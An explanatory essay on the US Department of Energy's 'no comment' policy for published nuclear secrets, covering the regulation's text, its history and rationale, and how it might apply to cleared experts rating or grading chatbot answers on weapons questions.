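# The US Department of Energy's "No Comment" Policy on Public Nuclear Information, and What It Means for Judging AI Models

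## Nuclear information that is public but still classified

The US Department of Energy's "no comment" policy applies to people with access to classified information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. If they see such information, or information they suspect is classified, in a book, in a newspaper or on a website, they may not confirm to outsiders that it is correct or that it is secret. The Department builds and maintains American nuclear warheads through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It also writes the secrecy rules that every other federal agency must follow for this kind of information. Those rules, including the no-comment policy, make up *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

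Under US law, nuclear information can remain classified even after it has been published. A library book or a chatbot might explain how some part of a warhead works. The explanation might be correct, or it might be a guess that one author made in the 1970s and others have copied since. Weapons scientists and classification officials would know which, but the "No Comment" policy doesn't allow them to say.

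### The categories of nuclear secrecy

Most US government secrets are classified when an official, acting under an executive order, judges that disclosing them would damage national security and marks them accordingly. These secrets are called National Security Information. Nuclear secrets are instead defined by statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material, which in practice means plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in this category until officials declassify them or move them to another category.

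Information can be moved out of Restricted Data into two other categories, and it stays classified in both. Formerly Restricted Data relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons. The Departments of Energy and Defense must agree to the move, and agree that the ordinary protections for defence secrets will be enough. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programmes. The Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence move it so that intelligence agencies can work with it. This category had no name until 2010, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that brought in the current version of Part 1045. Before then, the documents had no special marking to show that they were exempt from the automatic declassification that applies to other ageing secrets. That was a gap,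 because a foreign programme may have the same information as the American one.

The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on its subjects, whoever produces them. Nuclear information is therefore "born secret" (or "born classified"), meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, before any official has looked at it. A physicist working at home from library books could in principle create Restricted Data.

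Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the first atomic bombs, where all atomic-energy information was born classified. The Department of Energy's *Information Classification* (1997), a proposal for the first version of the present rules, argued that almost fifty years of declassification had reduced the category to a core, mostly weapon design and the means of getting weapons or materials. Under the proposal, officials would judge new information against a set of criteria. The Department conceded that this only played down the born-classified idea, and that Congress would have to amend the Act to abolish it. An article calling "born classified" the phrase that won't die appeared in a 2006 issue of the Department's classification newsletter, alongside *From the Director's Office*.

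The current regulation keeps this idea as a presumption. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the Department's Director of the Office of Classification rules on it. A separate procedure covers information that private people generate without a government contract. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it, and they must do so in writing. The Department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, but the notice need not give any details. It is not obvious from the text how the presumption and this procedure fit together, so a private author whose work fits the definition is in an uncertain position if the Secretary has not ruled on it.

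### Who decides

Declassifying nuclear information requires higher authority than classifying it. The Director of the Office of Classification can determine that new information is Restricted Data, but releasing it requires a decision by the Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, who also hears the final appeals. In 1997 the Department of Energy justified a similar arrangement by citing the special sensitivity of the material. Congress set the test for release in the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section after it. Officials must from time to time identify and declassify the data that "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security". (The "Commission" is the Atomic Energy Commission, whose powers in this field have passed to the Department.) If the data relate mainly to the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must also agree,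 and the president decides if the two departments cannot.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thought it unlikely that a president could make a nuclear secret unclassified simply by declaring it so (*Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, 2022). He was writing after Donald Trump's lawyers had appealed to presidential authority over the classified papers found at Mar-a-Lago.

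All of these officials decide whether information, meaning a fact or a piece of knowledge, is classified. Individual documents are reviewed by a far larger group, which the Department of Energy estimated in 1997 at hundreds or even thousands of government and contractor employees. They follow classification guides, which are detailed written instructions on which facts in a given field are secret and at what level. A fact can therefore be officially declassified while the documents that contain it stay classified until someone reviews them. The public also has no list to consult, because many guides are themselves classified and agencies must restrict even the unclassified ones to people who need them for their work.

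Outsiders may write to the Director of the Office of Classification with questions about the policies, and the Director tries to answer within sixty days. They may also propose that the Department declassify something. Neither route requires anyone to tell a reader whether a particular passage in a book is correct.

Part 1045 nearly got an expiry date in 2026. Under the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule meant to make the Department rejustify its regulations periodically, the whole part would have lapsed on 13 July 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. The Department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it was to take effect, because of adverse public comments. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that an identical proposal was still pending then. Expiry would have removed the no-comment policy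 in its present form, along with the criteria and presumptions described below, but would not have changed the Act's definition of Restricted Data.

### Why publication does not end the secrecy

Published information can stay classified because, under section 1045.60, an unauthorised disclosure "does not automatically result" in declassification. If the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible", however, the Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security will consider declassifying the information. The Department did not change the provision's content when it revised the 1997 rules in 2018.

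There are decent reasons to keep information classified after it has been published. If publication ended classification, anyone with a secret could declassify it by publishing it, and the division of powers described above would be pointless. Leaks are also often partial or obscure, and information that forty people have read in a little-known journal is, in practice, still worth protecting.

The second half allows for the possibility that secrecy can become pointless, but it requires less than it may seem to. The Director must examine the question but may then leave the information classified. The regulation sets no deadline and does not require anyone to announce that an examination took place or how it ended. Its list of definitions also has no entry for "authoritative" or "credible". If a detailed, well-sourced disclosure gets no official response, an outsider cannot tell whether the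 Department found it unconvincing, found it convincing but decided to keep the information secret, or never looked.

Declassification can lag behind public disclosure, as a case involving China shows. In 2006 the Department formally declassified the fact that China had obtained some Restricted Data on an American warhead, the W88, and perhaps the complete design. The press had already publicised this widely. Until then, people who handled the fact at work had to treat it as secret, although it concerned espionage and had no technical content to protect. The Department then classified the two-sentence memo authorising the declassification as Secret, and did not release it until 2011. Infowarrior's *Declassification Declassified*, a mailing-list copy of an item in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, describes the case and remarks that declassification often trails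 disclosure.

### What is presumed secret and what is presumed open

The guides are not public, so the closest public outline of what is classified is section 1045.80. The Department lists six areas there that it generally presumes to be Restricted Data and fourteen that it generally presumes to be unclassified. Many entries on the two lists cover the same subjects.

| Subject | Presumed secret | Presumed open |
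|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, including those of retired weapons; vulnerabilities of US weapons | The fact that weapons have certain safety features; generic effects of nuclear weapons |
| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapon work | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure |
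| Production | Details of the critical steps or components | General descriptions of the processes and the theory behind them |
| Reactors | Features peculiar to military reactors, above all naval ones | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology |
| Numbers | Specific deployments, yields and capabilities | The fact, time, place and yield range of US nuclear tests |

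Basic science is on the open side too, as is anything that bears solely on public health, worker safety or the environment.

The classified and unclassified columns differ mostly in degree of detail. A chapter on plutonium can therefore contain an unclassified sentence followed by a classified one, and a reader without access to the classification guides will not notice the change. The columns are also only presumptions. The Department explains that "generally" means as a rule and not in every instance, so an item's place on the list is only a starting point for officials' decisions.

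### How officials classify something new

To decide whether to classify new information, the Director of the Office of Classification follows section 1045.70. The information must first fall within the definition of Restricted Data, and its unauthorised release must be reasonably likely to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Director then checks that the information would not be classified for a prohibited reason, namely to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or a mistake, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Finally, the Director applies the presumptions and then seven criteria.

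Four of the criteria are about harm: whether publication would help someone to counter or otherwise endanger a US weapon, significantly help an adversary to develop nuclear weapons or make the materials for them, help terrorists (a criterion the Department added in 2018), or damage foreign relations. Two more are about benefit. One is the value of the information to public discussion, education and economic growth, and the other is any savings or gain in public acceptance for a government programme. The seventh is whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to experts in the field, that keeping it secret "would cast doubt on the credibility of classification programs". Although the law starts from secrecy, the information may not be classified if the Director is left with significant doubt about the need for it.

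The seventh criterion is consistent with section 1045.60, under which publicity does not end secrecy, because officials only weigh the fact that information is widely known, and that fact does not declassify anything by itself. It can count in favor of releasing old secrets as well as leaving new information unclassified, since the Department reviews its guides against the same criteria at least every five years and should declassify whatever no longer meets them. Publicity does prevent classification in one situation. The Department may classify a new development in a field that it has already declassified, and in 1997 it gave the example of a major breakthrough in reprocessing reactor fuel. It may not do so once the information has spread widely in the open literature, the regulation's term for whatever is publicly available.

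The reader with the library book still can't tell whether a claim in it is classified. A widely repeated claim may have been declassified long ago, it may have been reviewed and kept secret, or it may be wrong, in which case there might have been nothing to review.

### Language models and the open literature

The same uncertainty now affects chatbot users who have never read a book on the subject. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained to predict the next fragment of text in enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the public internet, and then trained further to answer questions. Unless developers filter it out, the training text includes public writing about nuclear weapons: declassified histories, textbook physics, hobbyists' guesses, errors that one author copied from another and, very probably, some statements that are both accurate and classified. The text has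 no reliable labels to distinguish these, and a model's answer can sound equally confident whichever it draws on. A model that searches the web can name the page it used, but the user still does not know whether that page is accurate. Developers and outside researchers who want to check a model's nuclear answers have the same problem as the library reader, but with thousands of answers to check and the same experts unable to comment.

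## What the rule forbids and what counts as a comment

The ban on comment by those experts is a single sentence in section 1045.65 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*. It applies to anyone with access to Restricted Data or to either of the two categories that officials have separated from it. When classified nuclear information, or information "suspected to be" classified, appears in the open literature, such a person may not "confirm or expand upon" its accuracy or its classification status. The text does not specify whose suspicion counts, but the section's heading refers to what cleared people "think" they are seeing, so it is presumably their own.

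A cleared person can break the rule by commenting on either the classification status of a public statement or its accuracy. A weapons scientist who tells a reporter that a certain paragraph is still secret has confirmed its status, even without saying whether it is true. Saying that a dimension in the paragraph is correct confirms its accuracy. The phrase "expand upon" also covers a scientist who supplies a detail missing from the paragraph without commenting on its status or accuracy.

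The rule's wording fits denials less well. Someone who calls a published claim nonsense isn't confirming or expanding on it in the ordinary sense, and a false claim may not be classified. But a scientist who wanted to debunk a bad bomb design would be unwise to rely on this, because the Department's instructions to its own staff forbid comment "about" technical accuracy, which includes denying a claim as well as confirming it.

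Under the section's other paragraph, a cleared person who copies potentially classified material from a public source into a new document must submit that document for a classification review, even if anyone can read the original online. Readers have more reason to believe a passage from a hobbyist's website once a warhead designer includes it in a report.

### Who has to keep quiet

Part 1045 governs people and agencies with access to nuclear secrets, as well as anyone who generates information that could turn out to be Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "person" to include companies, universities, US states and foreign governments. The no-comment duty, however, applies only to people with access. A university physicist who has never held a clearance can call a published claim right or wrong without violating this duty, and so can a software company with no cleared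 staff. A military officer with access is bound just as a Department employee is.

The Department of Energy's *HQ-111DE, Comprehensive Security Briefing*, a course for newly cleared headquarters employees, has a slide on the policy. Before collecting their badges, these employees must sign an agreement never to disclose classified information. *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), an internal department order, also required cleared employees to attend a classification briefing every year.

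The rule is less clear about people who have retired. The regulation refers to a person "with access", in the present tense, while the agreement has no end date. A retired designer plainly may not reveal secrets. It is harder to determine from the text whether the designer may tell a journalist that a published diagram is wrong, and a cautious one would decline.

### The definition of a comment

The regulation uses the word "commenting" without defining it. The definition is in the Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014), a set of instructions for the Department's federal and contractor employees. A comment is "any activity" that would allow someone without authorised access to locate classified information, or to confirm that it is classified or technically accurate.

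The test is therefore what an outsider could work out, whatever the employee said or meant, so nodding or highlighting a passage can count as a comment. The word "locate" covers something that the regulation's ban doesn't spell out, though the regulation gives location as one of its reasons. For example, an employee who advises a journalist to read chapter nine of a 600-page book with particular care greatly narrows the journalist's search, even without calling anything in the book secret or true.

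The ban on discussing status also covers classification reviews. Employees may not tell outsiders that a public document is under review, or how a review came out, because officials presumably don't review documents at random. Only the person who submitted the document may be told the result.

The bulletin also specifies an audience, which the regulation does not. Its bans apply to comments made to people who are "not authorized access to classified information". This may include colleagues with clearances. According to the headquarters briefing, access also requires a need to know the information for one's work, which neither rank nor a clearance confers. A careful employee would therefore treat a cleared accountant as unauthorized when the subject is warhead design. The bulletin is also broader than the regulation because it covers ordinary National Security Information as well as the nuclear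 categories.

### Reading, keeping and passing on

The rules for how employees may use a public document depend on whether it has classification markings, even though the Department of Energy concedes that markings are unreliable. The National Archives has released old papers that still have their original stamps and no visible sign of declassification. Classified information also appears on unmarked web pages. When it is unclear whether a marked document is classified, only the agency that produced it can decide, and employees must treat it as classified until it does.

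| Activity | Stamped document, status unclear | Unstamped document |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Not a comment if inadvertent | Not a comment |
| Emailing a link | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Saving | Not on an unclassified system | Allowed |
| Printing | Only on a printer whose memory clears itself; protect the copy | Allowed |

Employees may read the material in both columns unless the government issues contrary instructions about a particular leak. They must also report any classified information they come across in public sources, using secure channels if the document is stamped. The Department sometimes circulates an advisory about a serious leak, but it considers it neither possible nor wise to do so every time. The policy applies with or without an advisory.

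An employee who has only read a stamped document online does not need to have the computer cleaned afterwards. The Department warned that cleaning could be counterproductive because it would draw attention to the document. If a security team wiped the hard drive, colleagues could infer that the document was genuine, just as they could from a spoken comment.

### Collecting, citing and annotating

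The Department lets cleared people collect public writing on sensitive subjects, such as nuclear weapons and uranium centrifuges, because any informed researcher without a clearance could find the same material. They may also bookmark websites and circulate reading lists, as long as no title on a list is itself classified. But they must not limit a collection to publications that contain classified information.

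Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 public articles discuss centrifuges and ten of them contain a secret. An outsider who receives all 200 from a cleared engineer learns only what a librarian could have told them. If the engineer sends only the ten, the outsider has in effect received the findings of a classification review, even though the engineer hasn't marked or said anything. The selection raises the outsider's chance of picking an article that contains a secret from one in twenty to certainty.

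Read literally, the prohibition covers only collections in which every item contains secrets. An engineer who added two harmless articles to the ten would not violate it. The collection would still fall under the general definition of a comment, because any given article would have a ten-in-twelve chance of containing secrets, which is close to confirmation. Summaries raise a similar difficulty, since the writer chooses what to leave out. The Department of Energy says only that a basic summary of news articles may or may not be a comment, depending on its content.

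The rule is more specific about citations. A cleared author may cite a well-known public source that contains classified information if the vast majority of the source is unclassified and the reference does not point to the classified part. A footnote to a long history of the arms race would usually be allowed, but it might not be if it gave a page number. Authors are supposed to ask their local classification officer, so a weapons scientist's published bibliography has often been screened without its readers knowing.

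The bulletin is strictest about annotation. Employees must not mark public material in any way that shows it contains classified information, or that a classified passage in it is accurate. If someone does, a trained reviewer must examine the annotated copy, and the office must protect it at whatever level the guides require. A pencil tick in the margin can therefore make one copy of a paperback classified, even though its printed text is unchanged and every other copy remains on sale.

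### Speaking on a classified subject

If the rule required total silence, the Department could not hold a press conference. Employees whose official duties require them to speak about a classified subject, whether at a town hall meeting or with an uncleared technical expert, may therefore comment on a specific piece of information if they know that it is unclassified. This permission does not cover information whose status they have never looked up, even if they do not suspect that it is classified.

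This freedom creates a problem that the Department warns about in capital letters. An official who answers four questions about a weapon and says "no comment" to the fifth has probably revealed that the fifth answer is secret. The bulletin therefore suggests that employees consider a reply such as "We do not comment on this type of information" for any question in a classified area, such as weapon yields or stockpile locations.

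The words "this type" make the refusal cover a whole subject, such as yields or storage sites. The public already knows that these subjects are sensitive, so the refusal reveals nothing about the particular number in the question. But the formula works only when officials use it consistently, which means refusing some questions they could lawfully answer. An official who has just confirmed one yield cannot use the formula when asked about the next. The bulletin offers the formula as something to consider and leaves the judgement to the individual employee. This seems a weak point, because the harm comes from a pattern of answers, which may involve several speakers who have never consulted each other.

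### Exceptions and penalties

The Department of Energy acknowledges that safety, environmental or public health concerns may require it to discuss public documents that contain classified information. The bulletin does not define how serious a concern must be. The Department's separate security orders govern any official confirmation of a document's status or accuracy, so an employee who believes the public is in danger cannot rely on the exception alone to speak.

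An agency can also ask the Director of the Office of Classification for an exemption from one of Part 1045's "procedural provisions", or for permission to meet the provision's purpose by other means. It is debatable whether the no-comment rule is procedural, and an individual employee can't apply. People can criticise the policy itself, because the Code of Federal Regulations protects them from retribution for asking questions or "making a comment", in the everyday sense, about the Department's classification policies.

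The regulation and the bulletin differ on penalties. Section 1045.25 of the regulation reserves civil and criminal penalties for people who cause information to be misclassified through knowing, willful or negligent actions. Other violations, which would include an improper comment, may bring administrative sanctions such as a reprimand, suspension or dismissal. The bulletin lists the full range of penalties, up to criminal ones, for anyone who *intentionally* verifies classification status or accuracy to an uncleared person. The two are probably compatible, since the bulletin ties its penalties to "applicable laws" and a remark that conveys Restricted Data could break the Atomic Energy Act regardless of what Part 1045 provides.

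The bulletin's penalty clause is oddly inconsistent, too. It covers verifying the accuracy of classified information, but it also covers verifying the status of "any information", classified or not. Read literally, the clause would make an employee liable for assuring a reporter that a fact was unclassified, although the guidance on public speaking lets employees discuss facts they know to be unclassified. An employee can follow both rules by discussing the fact without commenting on its status.

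### The Doyle article

These rules work badly when the official status of a published work changes, as the case of James Doyle shows. Doyle was a nuclear policy specialist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American warheads. In early 2013 he published an article in the journal *Survival* arguing for the elimination of nuclear weapons. According to Doyle and press reports, laboratory reviewers cleared the article as unclassified before it was published, and officials later declared that it contained classified information. The laboratory dismissed him in 2014, and he called the dismissal retaliation for his views. The Federation of American Scientists lists a February 2015 report by the Department's Inspector General titled *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

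If that sequence is right, the article had already been published, without classification markings, when officials changed their ruling on it. Under the bulletin, Doyle's colleagues could still read it, keep a copy and email it to friends, but they could not tell outsiders whether it contained a secret or which sentence was at issue. The laboratory could tell Doyle its new ruling if he was the one who had submitted the article for review. But as a cleared employee, he could hardly complain in public that officials had classified his article, because that would reveal its classification status, which is one of the two things the rule forbids.

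Disciplining an author over a published article is an activity, so it could itself be a comment under the definition's wording. Once outsiders hear of the discipline, they have better evidence that the article contains something secret than any chance remark could give them. But if the laboratory had done nothing, it would have left a possible breach unanswered.

Outsiders also cannot settle whether the reclassification was proper. Officials are forbidden to classify information to spare an agency embarrassment, but anyone able to identify the disputed passage and explain why it was or wasn't secret would break the no-comment rule by doing so. The Department's *Identifying Classified Information* order, approved a few months after the dismissal, shields officials who misclassify a document from penalties if they acted within their authority and read the guidance reasonably, but that protection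 does not cover an author who relied on them.

### From the 1950 order to the 2026 proposal

The policy is older than any of these texts. In March 1950, weeks after President Truman announced that the United States would pursue the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered its staff and contractors not to discuss the subject in public, including facts that were already published and not secret. The order was cruder than the modern rule, which lets officials talk about what they know to be unclassified, but it avoided the problem of the fifth question because scientists who refused to discuss the hydrogen bomb at all revealed nothing through their pattern of answers.

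The first regulation came in December 1997, in a package that the Department of Energy (2018) later described as otherwise meant to make nuclear classification more transparent and accountable, with new ways for the public to complain and to propose declassification. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013) preserves the old rule, section 1045.22. By the mid-2000s, the Department's classification newsletter included guidance on what to do on finding secrets in the public domain.

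The Department of Energy revised the bulletin in August 2011 and again in September 2014. The 2014 revision addressed worries about stamped documents online. It also replaced "public domain" with "open literature", because a copyrighted book is not in the public domain in the strict sense, even if every library holds it.

The 2018 rewrite of Part 1045 brought several of these ideas into the regulation. The old rule forbade "authorized holders" of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data to confirm or expand upon "classified information in the public domain". The new rule refers instead to people with access, also covers secrets about foreign nuclear programmes, and adopts the term "open literature". It includes the bulletin's explanation of the harm and its requirement to review material copied from public sources. The Department gave general reasons for the rewrite, including lessons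 learned and feedback from other agencies, according to the notice in the Code of Federal Regulations entry.

The most important change was the addition of "suspected". Under the old wording, a scientist who confirmed a public claim that turned out to be unclassified had not broken the rule. Under the new wording, confirming it is a violation if the information was suspected of being classified. This helps employees, who no longer need to establish that something is secret before they know to keep quiet about it. It also makes their silence less informative, since it now covers an unknown amount of material that isn't secret. The drawback is that outsiders lose some honest answers that would have done no harm.

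The Department has apparently not updated the bulletin to match. Revision 2, apparently the latest, still cites section 1045.22, which no longer exists, and an internal order that the Department replaced ten days after issuing it. Its web page, the Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2015), was still online in April 2026. EFCOG, a group of the Department's contractors, has posted training slides from 2023 that refer to the same revision. The slides invite staff to talk about the policy, as long as they don't mention specific incidents or "GEN-16 situations".

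Part 1045 nearly got an expiry date in 2026 because an executive order of April 2025 required the Department to put such dates on its energy regulations, normally a year ahead. The Department of Energy (2026) chose a longer period for Part 1045 and six other parts because they bear on the protection of personnel, facilities, materials and information. According to Foley & Lardner, critics objected that regulations might lapse by default, even if the Department never held the consultations it promised. A group of states filed the State Attorneys General's *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled "Zero-Based Regulating"* (2026) on the last day for comments.

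The parallel proposal from the Department of Energy (2026) remained in place after the rule was withdrawn, but it does not appear to have led to a final rule. On 10 August 2026, the text of section 1045.65 was the same as it had been before the rule and the proposal.

### Applying the definition to a chatbot

Neither the regulation nor the bulletin mentions AI models, so readers must infer from the wording how they apply to a chatbot's answers. It isn't certain that such an answer counts as open literature. The Department's examples are publications and presentations, which exist before anyone asks for them, whereas a chatbot composes each answer on request for a single reader. But anyone can ask a public chatbot the same question and get a similar answer, and much of the content probably comes from public writing. A cleared person would be rash to assume that the rule doesn't apply, and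 the ordinary ban on disclosing classified information applies either way.

A physicist with a security clearance might ask a public chatbot how some part of a warhead works. Reading the reply is not a comment, just as reading a website is not. But many chatbots have a button for rating the answer, and the rating goes to the developer, whose staff mostly have no clearance. If the physicist suspects that the answer contains classified information, a thumbs-up for accuracy confirms that information to the staff. It would make little difference that the physicist typed no words or that the developer may never look at the rating, because the definition concerns what an activity would allow an outsider to confirm.

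Correcting the answer is worse. A physicist who replaces a wrong figure with the right one has expanded on the technical accuracy of a public claim, and may also have disclosed Restricted Data that wasn't already public, which is more serious than commenting. Citing a public source for the right figure doesn't solve this, because a citation that leads to the classified part of a document fails the bulletin's test. Even saying only "that's wrong" is risky, because the rule bans comments on accuracy.

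The physicist can comment more freely on answers that he or she knows to be unclassified, at least when official duties call for the discussion. Answers about textbook reactor physics would usually qualify. But if the physicist graded those answers and left the rest blank, the blanks would amount to the selective "no comment" that the Department warns about.

A published score is a harder case. Suppose cleared experts grade a model's answers to 100 weapons questions and announce only that it got 63 right. An outsider can't tell from the total which answers were correct, so on a narrow reading it confirms none of them. A perfect score would confirm all 100 to anyone with the questions and the answers. How much a lower score confirms depends on what else the experts publish. The choice of questions can also be a comment. If the experts wrote the test so that every correct answer was classified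 and then released the questions, they would have made the list that the bulletin forbids.

Grading the same answers for colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know would not count as a comment. The definition covers only what reaches other people, including most of those who build the models and nearly everyone who uses them.

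## Why confirming, denying or staying silent can disclose a secret

The official reason for the no-comment rule takes up one sentence of section 1045.65. Comment on classified information in the open literature "can cause greater damage to national security", according to the Code of Federal Regulations, by confirming where the information is, that it is classified or that it is accurate. The word "greater" implies that publication has already done some damage. The sentence does not explain how an expert's remark could add to it when anyone can already read the text. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

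1. Public claims about nuclear weapons are a mixture of true and false.
2. Outsiders cannot cheaply sort the true claims from the false ones.
3. An insider's word sorts them.
4. The sorted information helps someone to build a weapon.
5. Denials and selective silence also sort the claims.
6. The public loses less from silence than it would from disclosure.

If all six premises hold, cleared people should stay silent about every such claim, whether it is right or wrong. The text is already public, so the silence protects the knowledge of which parts to believe. Neither the regulation nor the Department's bulletin lays out the argument this way, and some of the premises are much weaker than others.

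### How much a single answer gives away

Suppose sixteen published accounts of a component contradict each other, exactly one is right, and an outsider has no reason to prefer any of them. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The outsider needs four such answers to find the right account, because each one halves the number of remaining accounts, so the uncertainty is 4 bits (log₂ 16 = 4). An official who confirms the right account supplies all 4 bits at once.

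If an official denies one of the wrong accounts, fifteen remain. The uncertainty is then log₂ 15, or about 3.91 bits, so the denial reveals about 0.09 bits, roughly one forty-third as much as the confirmation. But denials add up, and later ones reveal more.

| Accounts denied | Accounts left | Bits given away so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 | 4 |

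The fifteenth denial alone reveals a full bit. If all sixteen accounts might be wrong, a confirmation reveals more than 4 bits because it also rules out that possibility, while the first denial reveals slightly less than 0.09 bits. Bits measure only how much uncertainty an answer removes, so an answer could reveal four bits about the colour of a casing without helping anyone build a bomb.

Silence can give information away too. Suppose 100 claims have been published, each with a 20% chance of being true, so about 20 are true and 80 are false. If officials never respond to any of them, an outsider should still think each claim 20% likely to be true. If officials instead deny 90% of the false claims and say nothing about the true ones, they deny 72 claims and leave 28 unanswered, of which 20 are true. An unanswered claim is then about 71% likely to be true (20 ÷ 28), although nobody has confirmed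 anything.

### Whether outsiders can sort the claims themselves

Most of what the Department still presumes secret is detail, such as dimensions, materials and methods of manufacture, and public sources can disagree on these even when they agree on the basic principles of nuclear weapons. The public literature as a whole may no longer contain many errors, because the principles have been in print for decades and historians and physicists have had plenty of time to correct mistakes. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences accepted much of this argument in the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), which the Department had commissioned after the Cold War.

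A more serious objection is that a capable state can do its own sorting. It can calculate, run experiments and, if it is willing to bear the consequences, explode a test device. Insiders have conceded a version of this. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) came from about fifty experts, drawn largely from the weapons complex, who re-examined everything the Department kept secret. They divided information according to whether an adversary could find it independently:

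- Human decisions, such as military plans and shipping dates. No amount of research will reveal these, so an adversary needs a spy, a leak or an official's word.
- Facts of nature. Any skilled investigator can discover them eventually, although facts learned from nuclear explosions may stay out of reach for a long time.
- Methods and devices. These fall in between, because there may be several ways to reach the same result, and a clever adversary may find a different one cheaply.

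Under this scheme, an official's comment matters most for claims about where weapons are stored, and least for a physical constant that any good laboratory can measure. The group saw little value in trying to protect scientific results already published in academic journals, though it thought the details of how to use them might be worth guarding.

The usual reply is that the policy is no longer aimed mainly at capable states. The Soviet Union did not need old American designs, but a less skilled government or a terrorist group might, and the National Research Council thought that older, simpler designs might suit such a group better than modern ones. Published secrets could therefore still be worth protecting, in the words of the Department of Energy's review group, "albeit against a smaller set of potential adversaries". This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for silence depend on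 how hard it is for the weakest adversary who matters to sort accurate published information from inaccurate. That sorting gets easier as computing and expertise spread, and the review group urged officials to keep track of what outside investigators could do.

### Whether an insider's word settles anything

Insiders can be wrong, because most cleared people know only their own part of the programme and some exaggerate. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the congressional committee that oversaw the atomic programme, argued in a television debate that the programme was not too secretive. As an example of what scientists were eager to reveal, he told the audience that they were trying to build a "superbomb" with a thousand times the effect of the Nagasaki bomb. He was describing the hydrogen bomb, whose development was secret.

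Johnson also announced that the United States already had a bomb six times as effective as the Nagasaki one. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, calls this hyperbole for that date. A viewer who trusted Johnson completely would have believed both a real secret and an exaggeration. Johnson later said that he had relied on "public sources" and "simple logic", but Wellerstein rejects this explanation.

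Still, an insider who is sometimes wrong can be informative if he is more reliable than the other people talking. In *Knopf v. Colby* (1975), a dispute over a book by two former intelligence officials, a federal appeals court wrote that reporters may guess that something is so, but it is quite another thing to hear it from "one in a position to know of it officially". Johnson's committee seat gave his remark this kind of weight. The *Washington Post* put it on the front page just over two weeks after the broadcast, and the hydrogen bomb became a subject of public debate.

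### Whether knowing what is true helps to build a bomb

The premise that sorted information helps a weapon-builder is probably the easiest to attack. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make or steal, and without one of them even a perfect design is useless. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, physicists without access to secrets produced a plausible design from public sources. According to *Context*, the opening chapter of the 1995 review published by the National Academies Press, a country seeking nuclear weapons does not need classified information to build one. The committee concluded that the classification system alone cannot contain the nuclear threat.

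The same passage contains the counterargument that access to secrets would make a weapon easier to build or more effective. Some of the secrets also concern how to produce the material. A group with only enough material for one device would have more reason than a rich state to get the design right, since it would have none to spare for a test.

Both sides can cite Iraq's uranium enrichment program. In June 1991 international inspectors followed trucks leaving an Iraqi military site and photographed enrichment equipment. The Openness Advisory Panel's *Responsible Openness* (1997), a report by outside advisers to the Department, explains that the machines were based on an American design from the 1940s, using a method that the nuclear powers had long considered obsolete. Iraq had chosen it as the best fit for its inexperienced engineers, who tried hard to improve certain key components, failed,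 and went back to the original design. The panel concluded that officials should be careful about declassifying old technology. The failed improvements also suggest that an insider's confirmation or denial might have helped Iraq, which spent years finding out by trial which changes would not work.

But the inspectors found no sign that Iraq knew much Restricted Data. Perhaps American secrecy had worked, or perhaps Iraq got a long way without the secrets. The 1995 committee called the finding "gratifying" but admitted that it offered little guidance on how effective security measures were overall. The finding doesn't settle the argument about comments either. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that having true information sorted from false saves time and failed attempts. Nobody has publicly measured how much it saves, and for some claims the saving may be close to nothing.

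### Whether officials could at least deny what is false

In January 1997, the Department of Energy proposed a rule that fitted the argument for uniform silence more closely than the present one does. It would have barred cleared people from moving to "confirm, deny, or expand upon" public statements in any subject area that contained nuclear secrets, whether or not the particular statement was classified. The final rule, adopted that December and preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations, left out the word "deny" and no longer covered whole subject areas. The bulletin and the 2018 revision have since moved the policy partway back toward the draft.

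The broader draft would have avoided the problem of the fifth question, but it would also have stopped officials from correcting public statements that contained no secrets.

Critics can also use this arithmetic to argue against an absolute rule. The jump from 20% to 71% assumed that officials denied nine in ten false claims. If they denied only a quarter of them, the probability that an unanswered claim was true would rise from 20% to just 25%. Occasionally rebutting a dangerous or alarming falsehood would therefore seem to reveal very little.

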